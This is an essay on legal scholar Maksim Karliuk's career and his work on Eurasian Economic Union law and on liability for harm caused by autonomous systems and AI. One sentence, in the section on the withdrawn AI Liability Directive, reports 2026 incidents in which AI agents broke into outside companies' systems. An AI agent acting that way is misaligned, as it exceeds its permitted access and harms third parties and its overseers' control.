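# Maksim Karliuk: career and work on international law and AI ethics

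## Career: from EU law in Belarus to HSE, UNESCO and the London School of Economics

Maksim Karliuk is a legal scholar who works on international organisations and on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. He began by studying European Union law, particularly its influence on Belarus. In Moscow, he studied the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), an economic integration organisation made up of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. He later held a post at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and is now affiliated with the London School of Economics (LSE). His publications include a 2023 book on EAEU law, an article on who should answer for harm that autonomous systems cause, and a 2023 commentary on conflicts between principles of AI ethics.

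The move from trade blocs to AI was less of a jump than it sounds. At his Moscow institute Karliuk worked on both subjects at once, according to the profile that Atlas Corps, an American fellowship organisation, published of him. The subjects also share a legal problem. A body above the state writes a text, and then national governments and courts settle how much of it takes effect at home. (That is an inference from the work, not a motive that Karliuk has put on record.)

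### EU law and Belarus

Karliuk's early publications deal with how a country brings its laws closer to EU law, a process called legal approximation. They include a 2012 article in a journal of the Belarusian State University in Minsk, a paper for the think tank Belarusian Institute for Strategic Studies, and a chapter in a 2014 Routledge book.

Neighbouring states usually approximate their laws to EU law under a treaty with the EU. Its annexes list EU laws with a deadline for each, and the state's parliament rewrites domestic law to match, mostly in return for easier access to the EU market. Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia all signed such treaties in 2014. Belarus had nothing comparable. It signed a Partnership and Cooperation Agreement with the EU in 1995, but the EU froze ratification in 1997 over the country's turn to authoritarian rule, and the agreement never came into force. Belarusian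 ministries therefore had no treaty obligation to copy EU rules, and did so because the rules were useful or because exporters had to meet them anyway.

EU law also influenced Belarus indirectly. Belarus shares rules with Russia and Kazakhstan, first through a customs union and now through the EAEU, and some of those rules, such as those on product safety, follow EU models. Karliuk argued in *Russian Legal Order and the Legal Order of the Eurasian Economic Union* (2017) that the EAEU's judges had tried to take on an activist role, using approaches that came partly from the EU. Someone trained in EU law and interested in Belarus would have come across the Eurasian bloc sooner or later.

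### Bruges, Moscow and Ghent

Karliuk's two known degrees are both from Belgian institutions. He earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, in European Law at the Bruges campus of the College of Europe, a postgraduate school that has trained many EU officials. Atlas Corps gives no year for this degree. He completed a doctorate in law at Ghent University in 2018.

An LL.M. normally requires a first law degree, but it is unclear where Karliuk earned his. He published in the Belarusian State University's journal and later spoke at one of its conferences, but neither shows that he studied there.

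Between Bruges and the end of the doctorate comes Moscow. Karliuk was a research fellow at the HSE-Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, part of the National Research University Higher School of Economics (HSE). HSE employed him; neither of the two degrees comes from there. The exact dates of the post are missing, though two clues narrow them down:

- HSE's *Discussion on Legal Issues of the Eurasian Economic Union in Minsk*, a news item, has Research Fellow Karliuk speaking at a conference on 4 February of an unstated year. Both of his talks were about EAEU law. The founding treaty dates from May 2014, so the conference almost certainly took place in 2015 or later.
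- The Atlas Corps profile is undated, but in it Karliuk is a fellow at the institute and is still finishing the Ghent doctorate. That puts him in post at some point before the end of 2018.

Karliuk's talks at the Minsk conference give some idea of what the job involved. He spoke on how to secure the EAEU's legal order at a roundtable convened by Tatiana Mikhaliova, who headed a department at Belarus's National Center of Legislation and Legal Research. In a second session, on international law, he presented research on the legal force of the Union's acts. Judging by their titles, neither talk was about AI. His AI work appears only in the fellowship profile, where Atlas Corps describes him as researching the "regulatory framework for artificial intelligence" alongside regional integration. This still places his turn to AI in the Moscow years, before he finished his doctorate and before any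 sign of work with UNESCO.

Atlas Corps brings professionals from other countries to the United States and places them with host organisations. Karliuk's host was the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. According to the profile, he had ten years of legal research experience by then, but it doesn't date the fellowship or describe his work at Cato. The placement is not good evidence of his political views.

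### The 35 under 35 list

In 2021 Karliuk won a place on the Santander-CIDOB "35 under 35" list, according to his author profile on the Cambridge Blog. The list names 35 people aged 35 or younger who might become leaders in their fields, including officials, business and media professionals, activists and academics. CIDOB is the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, a research institute, and the bank Santander supports the list.

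Each edition has a theme, and the one for 2021 was algorithmic governance and artificial intelligence. CIDOB (2021) gave two reasons for choosing it. The first was that algorithms should in principle be neutral, but their design can reproduce existing prejudice, and it is hard to hold a public authority to account for using algorithms that nobody can audit. The second was that the EU, the United States and China had different approaches to AI and were competing to be the model for others. The members were to consider, among other questions, whether countries could reach global agreements on ethical AI.

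CIDOB announced the names at an online event on 11 November 2021, followed by a private session for members of that year's list and the previous one. The list is modest evidence about Karliuk, because it rewards promise across several professions rather than any particular piece of work. Within weeks, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which partly answered the organisers' question about global agreements.

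### UNESCO

Karliuk's UNESCO post matters most for the later writing on AI ethics, but there is little evidence for it. The best evidence is a conference announcement in which Sockheng Thai, a student collaborator at the Brussels AI institute FARI, introduced Karliuk as a programme specialist in Social and Human Sciences at UNESCO in Paris who would speak about the Recommendation. Programme specialist is a staff title in UN agencies, well below the heads of sectors. The 2023 commentary is consistent with the announcement, since it includes a note that its views are not necessarily UNESCO's. Neither source gives the post's dates or duties.

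The announcement doesn't give a year either, only "this coming July". But Thai also described Karliuk as a current member of a European Commission expert group on AI and data in education and training. The group worked from 8 July 2021 to 14 June 2022, according to IEU Monitoring (2022), a news service on EU affairs. The Recommendation dates from November 2021. If Thai's description was up to date, the announcement dates from the first half of 2022, and Karliuk was at UNESCO by then.

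The Commission set up the expert group to help prepare ethical guidelines for teachers on using AI and data, and the group contributed a background report on the ethics of education and the issues AI raises there. When the Commission named the 25 members, Research Professional News counted 15 individual experts, six sectoral bodies, one startup and three intergovernmental organisations. Those three organisations must be UNICEF, UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, because ENETOSH, a European network for safety and health education, lists representatives of all three among the members. Karliuk may have represented UNESCO or been one of the 15 individual experts. The first seems more likely for someone on UNESCO's staff, but none of these accounts confirms it.

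On the available evidence, Karliuk did not write the Recommendation; a separate Ad Hoc Expert Group drafted it. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation* (2020), a public consultation on an initial version brought in more than 50,000 comments, the experts revised the text in August and early September 2020, and UNESCO then sent it to the member states for written comments. The experts had support from the head of Social and Human Sciences and from the section for bioethics and the ethics of science. Karliuk later appears in this part of UNESCO, but there is no evidence that he helped draft the Recommendation or that he had joined the organisation by 2020.

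The Recommendation is soft law, which guides conduct but is not legally binding. UNESCO's constitution still requires member states to put recommendations before their competent authorities and report on what they have done. Soft law can also work through government purchasing. If a ministry buys AI systems only from suppliers that have carried out an impact assessment, it will change what suppliers do without any new statute. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), a questionnaire for governments that want to put the Recommendation into practice, gives procurement guidelines as its example of soft law.

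That questionnaire gives a good idea of what Karliuk's part of UNESCO was doing in these years. The Recommendation called for it because countries start from very different places. UNESCO's secretariat wrote a first draft with indicators under five headings: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. More than 20 outside experts then commented on the draft in five subgroups, one for each heading, and the secretariat revised it. UNESCO launched the result in Prague on 13 December 2022.

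In each country, an independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team drawn from government, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO. The legal questions cover whether the country has a national AI strategy, whether the strategy has a budget, whether it requires an impact assessment before some systems go into use, and whether anyone has checked if it works. The result is a report on the country's strengths and gaps, and UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries.

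The methodology was secretariat work, done in the sector where Karliuk had a post, and probably in the same year. It is the kind of work a programme specialist there would do, but better evidence is needed before crediting him with it.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Karliuk was also a member of four working groups for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. General-purpose models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the companies that provide them, and the code sets out ways to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies that follow the code a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, which they would otherwise have to show by other means. The code is soft law, like the UNESCO Recommendation, but unlike the Recommendation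 it is backed by binding law.

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting process to companies, academics, civil society and rights holders, and nearly a thousand participants joined the first plenary in September 2024. The four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and governance within companies. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the successive drafts, while ordinary members read the drafts, attended meetings and sent comments. Karliuk's membership of all four groups shows that he followed the whole process, but not how much of the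 final text, if any, came from him.

When the code came out, Karliuk voiced concern about human agency and autonomy. The only record of this is a copy of his Bluesky profile that lacks the original post, so his reasons are unknown. The code does address the subject. Its safety chapter requires companies to assess four particular systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A person might reasonably think this too narrow, because people can gradually hand over their judgement to a machine without being manipulated. We can't tell whether that was Karliuk's complaint.

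### The London School of Economics

The Cambridge Blog describes Karliuk's work as being "at the intersection of law, policy and philosophy". His philosophical work includes an essay on Karl Popper's paradox of toleration, the argument that a society that tolerates even those who want to destroy tolerance will eventually lose it.

Karliuk is currently affiliated with LSE, based on the entry for his 2017 article on SSRN, an online repository of research papers, which lists LSE and its Houghton Street address under his name. The article is dated May 2017 and was posted in June 2020, but authors can change the affiliation on their SSRN accounts at any time, so these dates don't show when he joined LSE. The entry gives no job title, so he could be a student, a researcher or a member of staff.

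## The legal order of the Eurasian Economic Union

Most of Karliuk's research at HSE concerns whether EAEU law can work independently of the Union's member states. The EAEU's founders borrowed much of its design from the EU, where common rules bind governments even against their wishes. Karliuk started publishing on this question in 2015, when the founding treaty had only just come into force and the Union's court had decided almost nothing, so in his early papers he mostly assessed the treaty's text. He first concluded that EAEU law could hardly work in this way, but by 2023 he thought that it could, with heavy qualifications.

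### What made EU law autonomous

A legal order is a body of rules together with the institutions that make, interpret and enforce them. It is autonomous if it can work by its own rules and under its own court, without depending on the law of the member states. There is no agreed definition more exact than that. As Karliuk (2015), in *The Eurasian Economic Union*, points out, even the European Court of Justice (ECJ) never defined autonomy, although it relied on the idea for decades. It did name two main features:

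- **Direct effect:** people can rely on a rule of EU law in a national court, and the judge has to apply it as if the national parliament had passed it.
- **Primacy:** if an EU rule and a national rule conflict, the EU rule wins, even if the national one is newer. Normally a later law overrides an earlier one, so without primacy a parliament could escape an EU obligation by passing a new statute.

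The ECJ established direct effect in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) and primacy in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). Both cases came from national judges through the preliminary ruling procedure, in which a national court pauses a case, asks the common court what a rule means, and then decides the case in light of the answer. Karliuk emphasizes the last step because a government finds it harder to ignore a judgment from its own courts than one from abroad.

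### Who decides, and who can block

The EAEU has no parliament, and its highest body is the Supreme Council, which under the founding treaty consists of the member states' heads of state. Below it is the Intergovernmental Council of prime ministers, and below that the Eurasian Economic Commission. The Commission consists of a Council of deputy prime ministers and a Board of officials who have a duty to act independently of their governments.

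Only the Board normally decides by qualified majority, so the other states can outvote a government only there. A state that dislikes a decision can refer it to the next level, and from there up to the Supreme Council. A Belarusian diplomat called this mechanism "the Belarusian elevator" because Belarus had proposed it in the treaty negotiations. Every level above the Board decides by consensus, and Karliuk calls the mechanism essentially a veto. He doesn't say what happens to the decision if the Supreme Council can't agree either, and the strength of the veto depends on that.

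Following the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, Karliuk argues that voting rules matter even though EU ministers also settle most things by consensus. Ministers have more reason to compromise when they know the others can call a vote than when they have a veto and can wait.

Dragneva (2016) took a similar view of the treaty in *The Eurasian Economic Union*, a paper that cites Karliuk's. She compared the 2014 treaty with earlier agreements between Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and found that it reversed a trend towards stronger common institutions. Politicians described the result differently depending on the audience. Kazakhstan's president said that the treaty ruled out any limit on Kazakh sovereignty. In dealings with the EU, however, the Union's leaders stressed that sovereignty had passed to the common bodies, so the EU should negotiate with the bloc.

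### Which rules apply directly

"Law of the Union" covers the founding treaty, other international agreements and the decisions of the Union's bodies. The treaty makes only the Commission's decisions directly applicable, so they become part of national law without a national act to implement them. This was an innovation for the region, where most earlier agreements had needed such an act.

But the treaty has no rule for conflicts between a Commission decision and a national statute. A draft that the Kazakh side published in 2013 gave all the Union's legal acts priority over national legislation, but Karliuk notes that the drafters removed this from the final version. Which one prevails therefore depends on each country's own law, and the countries differ a lot.

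In Kazakhstan, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2009 that decisions of the Commission's predecessor counted as functioning law. In Belarus, such decisions would rank below statutes and presidential decrees. A newer Belarusian statute could override even the founding treaty, because Belarus ratified it by an ordinary statute. Russia, Armenia and Kazakhstan put ratified treaties above ordinary legislation. The position in Kyrgyzstan is unclear. Several EU countries changed their constitutions to accommodate EU law, but none of the EAEU's members did this for Union law.

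In 2015, Karliuk thought these national obstacles mainly limited the effectiveness of Union law, and not necessarily its autonomy. This is slightly at odds with treating direct effect and primacy as the main features of autonomy. The two views can perhaps be reconciled because EU law claims primacy on its own authority, whatever a national constitution provides. On that reading, the EAEU treaty's silence on primacy is a problem for autonomy, while the Belarusian rules are a problem for compliance.

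### What the Court can and cannot do

The EAEU Court must ensure that states and Union bodies apply Union law uniformly. Member states can sue each other or the Commission. Businesses, including foreign ones, can challenge a Commission decision that directly affects their economic rights, which Karliuk considers a strength of the Court.

The Commission, however, can't take a member state to court. In the EU, the European Commission does this routinely, and governments tend to comply with the judgments. EU governments rarely sue each other, partly because the defendant might sue back. The EAEU's predecessor, the Eurasian Economic Community (EURASEC), let the Commission refer a state to its court, although the accused state could block the referral. EAEU states can still sue each other, and one had done so by 2017.

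Enforcement is weak too. The Court has no express power to impose penalties. If a state ignores a judgment, the matter can go to the Supreme Council, which decides by consensus, and the leader of the state that lost the case gets a vote.

The Court's statute also bars judges from giving Union bodies new powers and from changing or invalidating existing rules. Member states nominate the judges, the Supreme Council appoints them, and a state can start proceedings to remove one. At the ECJ, only the other judges and the court's legal advisers, the Advocates General, can remove a judge, and they must be unanimous. EAEU judges can also publish dissenting opinions, but Karliuk worries that this exposes them to pressure, because a government can see who disagreed with whom.

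### The missing preliminary ruling procedure

Karliuk (2016) argues in *The Limits of the Judiciary Within the Eurasian Integration Process* that the most important gap is the lack of a preliminary ruling procedure, which existed under EURASEC but was dropped from the EAEU treaty.

Two importers, one in Minsk and one in Almaty, could bring in the same machine, and one could pay a higher duty because their customs offices read the same Union rule differently. If both went to their national courts, each judge would decide alone, and the two might well disagree. In the EU, either judge could pause the case and ask the ECJ what the rule means, and a court of last resort would have to ask. The importers couldn't take their customs offices to the EAEU Court either, because a business can sue there only over something the Commission did or failed to do.

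The procedure also lets ordinary litigants act as a check on their governments, since anyone in a national lawsuit can argue that the state is breaking common rules. It gets heavy use in the EU, where the ECJ had received 8,710 such requests by the end of 2014, almost as many as the 8,901 cases that parties had brought to it directly.

The EAEU's founders gave up the procedure by which national courts could request rulings after its only use in the EURASEC Court, which operated from 2012 to 2014, went badly. The Supreme Economic Court of Belarus asked for a ruling, and the EURASEC Court accepted the request on 22 April 2013. Two weeks later the Belarusian court asked to withdraw the request, and it asked again in June. The EURASEC Court ruled anyway on 10 July, on the grounds that stopping would go against "procedural economy" and might cause delay.

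It is hard to see how withdrawing a case would delay it. According to a book co-written by one of the judges, the idea came from the ECJ's draft rules of procedure. The ECJ can proceed despite a withdrawal if it has already finished deliberating, because other courts may have paused similar cases to wait for the answer. Belarus withdrew early, and, as Judge Smirnov wrote in a dissent, there was no proof that similar cases were waiting. The majority still declared its ruling directly effective in every member state. Karliuk suspects that the judges, having finally received their first request, wanted to use it to establish the court's authority.

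In a case brought by the company Yuzhny Kuzbass, the EURASEC Court had already declared a Commission decision void for everyone, not just the parties, although no text explicitly gave it that power.

Karliuk blames what followed on both the judges, for overreaching, and the governments, for overreacting. The timing fits his account, but he doesn't cite any negotiator who linked the removal of the procedure to the Belarusian case. Dragneva's account suggests that governments were taking back power more generally and might have dropped the procedure however the judges had behaved. Karliuk partly accepts this, since he also describes the removal as one of a range of measures states used to protect their power.

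As a partial substitute, a state can authorise its own bodies, including courts, to ask the EAEU Court for a clarification. The answer is only advisory, and each government decides whether its judges may ask. Karliuk found this "not reassuring" but said practice would show whether it could work.

### The Russian Constitutional Court

Russia's Constitutional Court has claimed some of the authority that a common court would need. In 2013 it decided that its own interpretation of the common Customs Code applied in Russia. A Russian commercial court later asked it to review a customs union rule on exemptions from import duty, and in March 2015 it held that it could review Commission decisions where human rights or the foundations of the constitutional order were at stake. In the EU, by contrast, a judge who thinks an EU rule is invalid has to ask the ECJ.

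National constitutional courts in the EU also have reservations about EU law, so this alone doesn't make the EAEU unusual. Karliuk was more worried about a July 2015 ruling by Russia's Constitutional Court concerning the European Court of Human Rights. The Constitutional Court held that Russia could set aside an international obligation if this was the only way to avoid violating its constitution. It added that if an international court departs from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, the state may refuse to carry out the judgment because it never agreed to the resulting obligation. In January 2017, the Constitutional Court relied on the 2015 ruling to block a large payment to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

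The same reasoning could be used against the EAEU Court, and might be more effective there, because that court has no list of human rights of its own and so has less basis for answering the Constitutional Court's human rights objections. Karliuk was warning about a future risk, and his 2017 article doesn't describe any case in which Russia had refused to carry out an EAEU judgment. It describes the Constitutional Court's approach to the EAEU Court up to then as fairly careful.

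### From "lags behind" to "fragile autonomy"

The 2015 paper concluded that the EAEU was still largely an intergovernmental organisation, meaning one that its member states control. *The Eurasian Economic Union* (2017), a journal article on the same subject, kept the main finding that the EAEU was less autonomous and less effective than the EU.

The title of *The Disintegration of the Judiciary Within Eurasian Integration* (2019) is a pun on how the reforms had "dis-integrated" national courts from the common one. Karliuk still expected the Court to struggle, but he now argued that the attempt to restrict how its judges interpret the law would hardly affect the law's development. This is plausible given that the ECJ derived the primacy of EU law from treaties that didn't mention it.

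*The Emerging Autonomous Legal Order of the Eurasian Economic Union* (Karliuk, 2023, Cambridge University Press) brings this work together and adds case studies of Russia and Belarus. Russian law was at first among the most open to international law in the region but gradually became one of the most restrictive, while Belarusian law was restrictive from the start.

*Fragile Autonomy* (Karliuk, 2023), a short essay about the book, compares regional integration to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't give in to the Sirens, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The states are presumably Odysseus, and the common institutions the crew. States accept binding rules because they expect to be tempted to break them later. On this reading, the elevator and the consensus rule seem to let Odysseus untie himself.

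Karliuk concludes in the book that an autonomous legal order is emerging, but that its autonomy is "fragile". The member states have given up the power to make binding decisions in some fields, and some Union rules have elements of direct applicability, direct effect and primacy. But he doubts that officials and judges are independent, and sees no workable way to ensure that courts in all five countries interpret the law uniformly. He declined to predict whether the order would remain fragile, partly because of Russia's war against Ukraine.

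### A more favourable reading, and the book's reception

Entin and Pirker (2018) gave an earlier and more positive assessment in *The early case law of the Eurasian Economic Union Court*. They examined the Court's first years, whereas Karliuk had little but the statute to go on when he wrote his working papers. In their view, the Court had taken the first steps towards an autonomous legal order, interpreted the law to create a system of remedies, and started to build a common market through its rulings.

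Karliuk mostly treats the differences from the EU as shortcomings. Entin and Pirker attribute some to the institutions the Court has to work with and others to deliberate choices by the judges, who wanted their own balance between autonomy and openness to international law. If they are right, distance from the EU model is a poor measure of failure.

By 2023 the two sides were fairly close on whether an autonomous legal order was emerging. The missing link between the EAEU Court and national courts is harder to dismiss. If a judge in Minsk or Almaty has no right to ask the Court about a Union rule, even good rulings from the Court can't settle how that judge treats the rule.

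No independent review of the book has been found. The publisher prints five endorsements, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and some of these come from people who worked at institutions connected to Karliuk or the Union. Inge Govaere taught at Ghent and the College of Europe, where Karliuk studied. Entin, who praised the book's critical appraisal of the Union, held posts at HSE and the EAEU Court.

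Russian-speaking lawyers still discuss the problem that Karliuk identified. The *Annual report 2025* of ICLRC, a Russian research centre on international law, includes work on a preliminary reference procedure for the EAEU Court among its publications. In a chapter on rethinking the Court's powers after its first decade, Petrenko (2025) describes a growing demand to expand them so that the Court can ensure the uniform application of Union law.

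## Who answers for harm done by an autonomous system

Karliuk's main piece on liability is *The Ethical and Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign policy think tank in Moscow. The article is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2018, while he was at HSE, because the latest event he mentions is the launch of France's AI strategy in late March 2018, which he calls recent. The council listed him with the same HSE job title in December 2018, when it published *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a working paper he wrote with Dmitry Scheftelowitsch and three others.

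The law mostly holds people responsible for harm they could have foreseen. But a system that learns from experience can do things its makers couldn't have predicted. It can also act independently of its makers and operators, which makes it hard to work out who is responsible.

Suppose a courier company buys a delivery robot. Over hundreds of trips the robot learns to save time by cutting a corner where the pavement is usually empty. One evening the pavement isn't empty, and the robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. Nobody programmed the shortcut and nobody at the company knew about it. (The example isn't Karliuk's; he discusses the options in general terms.)

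Karliuk's own example, a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident, is in one way easier than the delivery robot. Nobody made a choice about the pedestrian in the robot's case, but if the car follows a rule about whose life comes first, someone wrote that rule. According to Karliuk, Mercedes representatives said that their cars would put passengers first, and Germany's transport ministry replied that choosing by such criteria would be illegal and that the manufacturer would be responsible for any injury or death. He also asks what would stop China's government from making cars sacrifice people with low social credit ratings, though he cites no evidence that it had considered this.

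### Animals and dangerous machines

The simplest option is to treat the robot as property. Ordinary property doesn't act against its owner's wishes, but animals do, so Karliuk considers them next. Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code applies the general rules on property to animals. Article 1064 then requires whoever caused the harm to compensate the victim in full. For an animal, that is normally the owner, so the courier company would pay.

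A company whose robot causes harm might avoid liability under Article 1064, which generally frees defendants who prove that they weren't at fault. Karliuk doesn't discuss this defence. It might well succeed for a company that maintained its robot and followed the manual, though a dog owner who let the dog off its lead will struggle to use it.

Karliuk also objects that criminal law doesn't allow reasoning by analogy, so the rules on animals couldn't support a prosecution, and that those rules mainly concern pets, which people can reasonably expect to be harmless. Some lawyers outside Russia would prefer the stricter rules for wild animals, but then someone would have to decide which robots are like pets and which are like wild animals. Karliuk also worries that strict rules would discourage developers.

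The same problem comes up with "sources of increased danger", such as vehicles and machinery. Under Article 1079, whoever operates one must pay for the harm it causes, unless the harm resulted from force majeure or the victim's intent. This is a form of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so the courier company would owe the pedestrian compensation even if it had done everything right.

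Karliuk has difficulty deciding which AI systems count as a source of increased danger. A driverless lorry surely does, while a knee-high robot moving at walking pace might not. In guidance to lower courts in 2010, Russia's Supreme Court described a source of increased danger as an activity that is more likely to cause harm because people can't fully control it. That is close to Karliuk's own description of autonomous systems, which makes the problem look more manageable than he suggests. Of the analogies in his article, the one with sources of increased danger looks best for the pedestrian.

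### Companies and direct liability

Lawmakers could give robots legal personality, which companies already have and which means they can hold rights and duties in law. Karliuk points out that the law is flexible about what can be a legal person: New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as one in 2017, and India's Supreme Court did the same for the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, in 2000. No one would have to show that a robot has free will, since courts hold companies liable without settling whether a company can have intentions.

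If a robot were held liable as a company is, the robot itself would owe the pedestrian money. Karliuk finds the analogy incomplete because a company's acts always originate with people, even if nobody can tell which ones, and criminal liability usually requires identifying an individual who acted for the company. The robot's shortcut may not originate with any person. He does not mention the practical problem that a robot, unlike a company, has no assets unless somebody provides them.

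The last option is to hold the system directly liable because of what it can do, without borrowing the rules for companies. Karliuk, citing the legal theorist Jaap Hage, reports the view that there are "no fundamental reasons" against this. The council's website prints the sentence as a pull quote without its attribution, so a skimming reader could easily take it for Karliuk's own conclusion.

His actual conclusion is more cautious. He asks whether such liability is necessary or desirable, at least for now, and suggests that making programmers or users liable might work better. But that could slow innovation, so he calls for people to keep looking for a balance and to think more about what AI development is meant to achieve. Otherwise, he warns, we might repeat a 17th-century Russian case in which the authorities exiled goats to Siberia.

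### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

Karliuk treats the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, as the EU's first step towards regulating AI. It asked the European Commission to propose legislation and to choose between two approaches:

- **Strict liability:** the victim would have to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning.
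- **Risk management:** liability would fall on whoever was in a position to minimise the risk, whether or not they had been negligent.

The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims of uninsured robots. Responsibility would depend on how much instruction the robot had received and how autonomous it was. The longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsibility that person would bear, although skills gained from training were to be distinguished from those the robot had taught itself. That distinction would be hard to apply to the courier company's robot, which learned its shortcut on the job.

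Karliuk summarises much of the resolution but omits its most controversial part, which is odd in an article that discusses legal personality at length. One of the six options the resolution listed for the Commission to study was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution also held that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

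In April 2018 more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and medicine objected to the proposed status in an open letter to the Commission, calling it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They also thought that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), a legal blog at Utrecht University.

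The letter argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. It also argued that a status modelled on companies wouldn't work, because a company has people to represent and direct it. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* quotes this second argument, which is very close to Karliuk's objection.

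Mady Delvaux, the MEP who led the work on the resolution, replied that the aim had been to start a discussion, not to present electronic personhood as the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). The text of the resolution supports this. Karliuk's examples also provide a reply to the human rights argument, since lawmakers can give a river some rights without giving it all the rights of a person. The argument about companies is harder to answer, because even the Whanganui River has human representatives who act on its behalf.

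Zevenbergen and co-authors (2018) took a middle position. They listed five kinds of condition for AI personhood (technological, economic, legal, moral and social) and thought AI was unlikely to meet them soon. It isn't clear what personhood would add anyway, since if a robot broke a pedestrian's wrist, insurance or a fund could pay for the injury without making the robot a person.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

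EU lawmakers kept responsibility with people and companies. In 2020 the Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed a milder law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts presume a causal link and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's official history of the bill.

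If the courier company had ignored an instruction to keep its robots off narrow pavements, the pedestrian would still have had to prove that failure. But a court could then have presumed that the failure led to the accident, without making the pedestrian explain how the software chose its route. The company could have tried to prove otherwise.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and published the formal notice on 6 October. It said it foresaw no agreement, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on EAPIL's private international law blog. The Commission left open the possibility of a new proposal or a different approach. Governments had opposed the directive, as had the Parliament's internal market committee, which called it premature and unnecessary.

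The dispute continued in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green MEPs wanted new liability legislation, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. The Commission defended the withdrawal, pointing to the AI Act and new rules on product liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who negotiated the AI Act, disagreed, arguing that fines under the Act can punish a company but don't compensate its victims.

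### The new product liability rules

The EU did adopt the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. The pedestrian could sue the robot's manufacturer, and also the maker of the navigation software if the defect was in that software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

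The directive addresses the problem Karliuk started from. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software still under their control. The robot's maker therefore couldn't avoid liability just because the robot learned the shortcut after the sale.

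The pedestrian still has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. Karliuk's example of a secret algorithm is useful here. An American defendant received a long sentence partly on the basis of software that predicted the risk of reoffending, and couldn't examine its method because it was a trade secret. Karliuk writes that the appeal failed because of this secrecy. If he means *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016, that isn't quite right. The defendant did complain about the secrecy, among other things, but the court rejected that complaint partly because the score was not the only basis for the sentence.

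Under the new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so it wouldn't help someone whom a biased algorithm had treated unfairly.

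The directive leaves two other gaps in the robot case. First, manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence revives some of the old concern with foreseeability, and courts will have to reconcile it with the rule on unexpected behaviour. Second, the courier company isn't liable under the directive merely for using the robot. A claim against it would depend on national law, and the withdrawn directive was supposed to make such claims easier.

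Karliuk's article doesn't consider product liability as a model, although the 2017 resolution discusses it. Russian law has a version of it in Article 1095 of the Civil Code, which makes sellers and manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods. But this rule applies only to goods bought for consumer purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover a robot that a courier company bought for its business.

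EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December, and older robots stay under the 1985 rules. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, found that in about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had draft laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small businesses, reported that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

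Delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a pedestrian would have to use the existing national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Russia's experimental regimes

Russia has made a narrower change. Since 2021, its experimental legal regimes have let companies test new technology under relaxed rules. A July 2024 amendment requires participants to insure their liability for harm that their AI causes to people's lives, health or property, and provides for a commission to investigate such harm.

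This resembles the compulsory insurance that the European Parliament suggested in 2017, but it applies only to companies in the test schemes. If the courier company took part in one, its insurer could pay the pedestrian once the company's liability was clear. Otherwise, the pedestrian would still have to rely on the general rules of the Civil Code, including Articles 1064 and 1079. It is unclear how well the insurance requirement has worked in practice.

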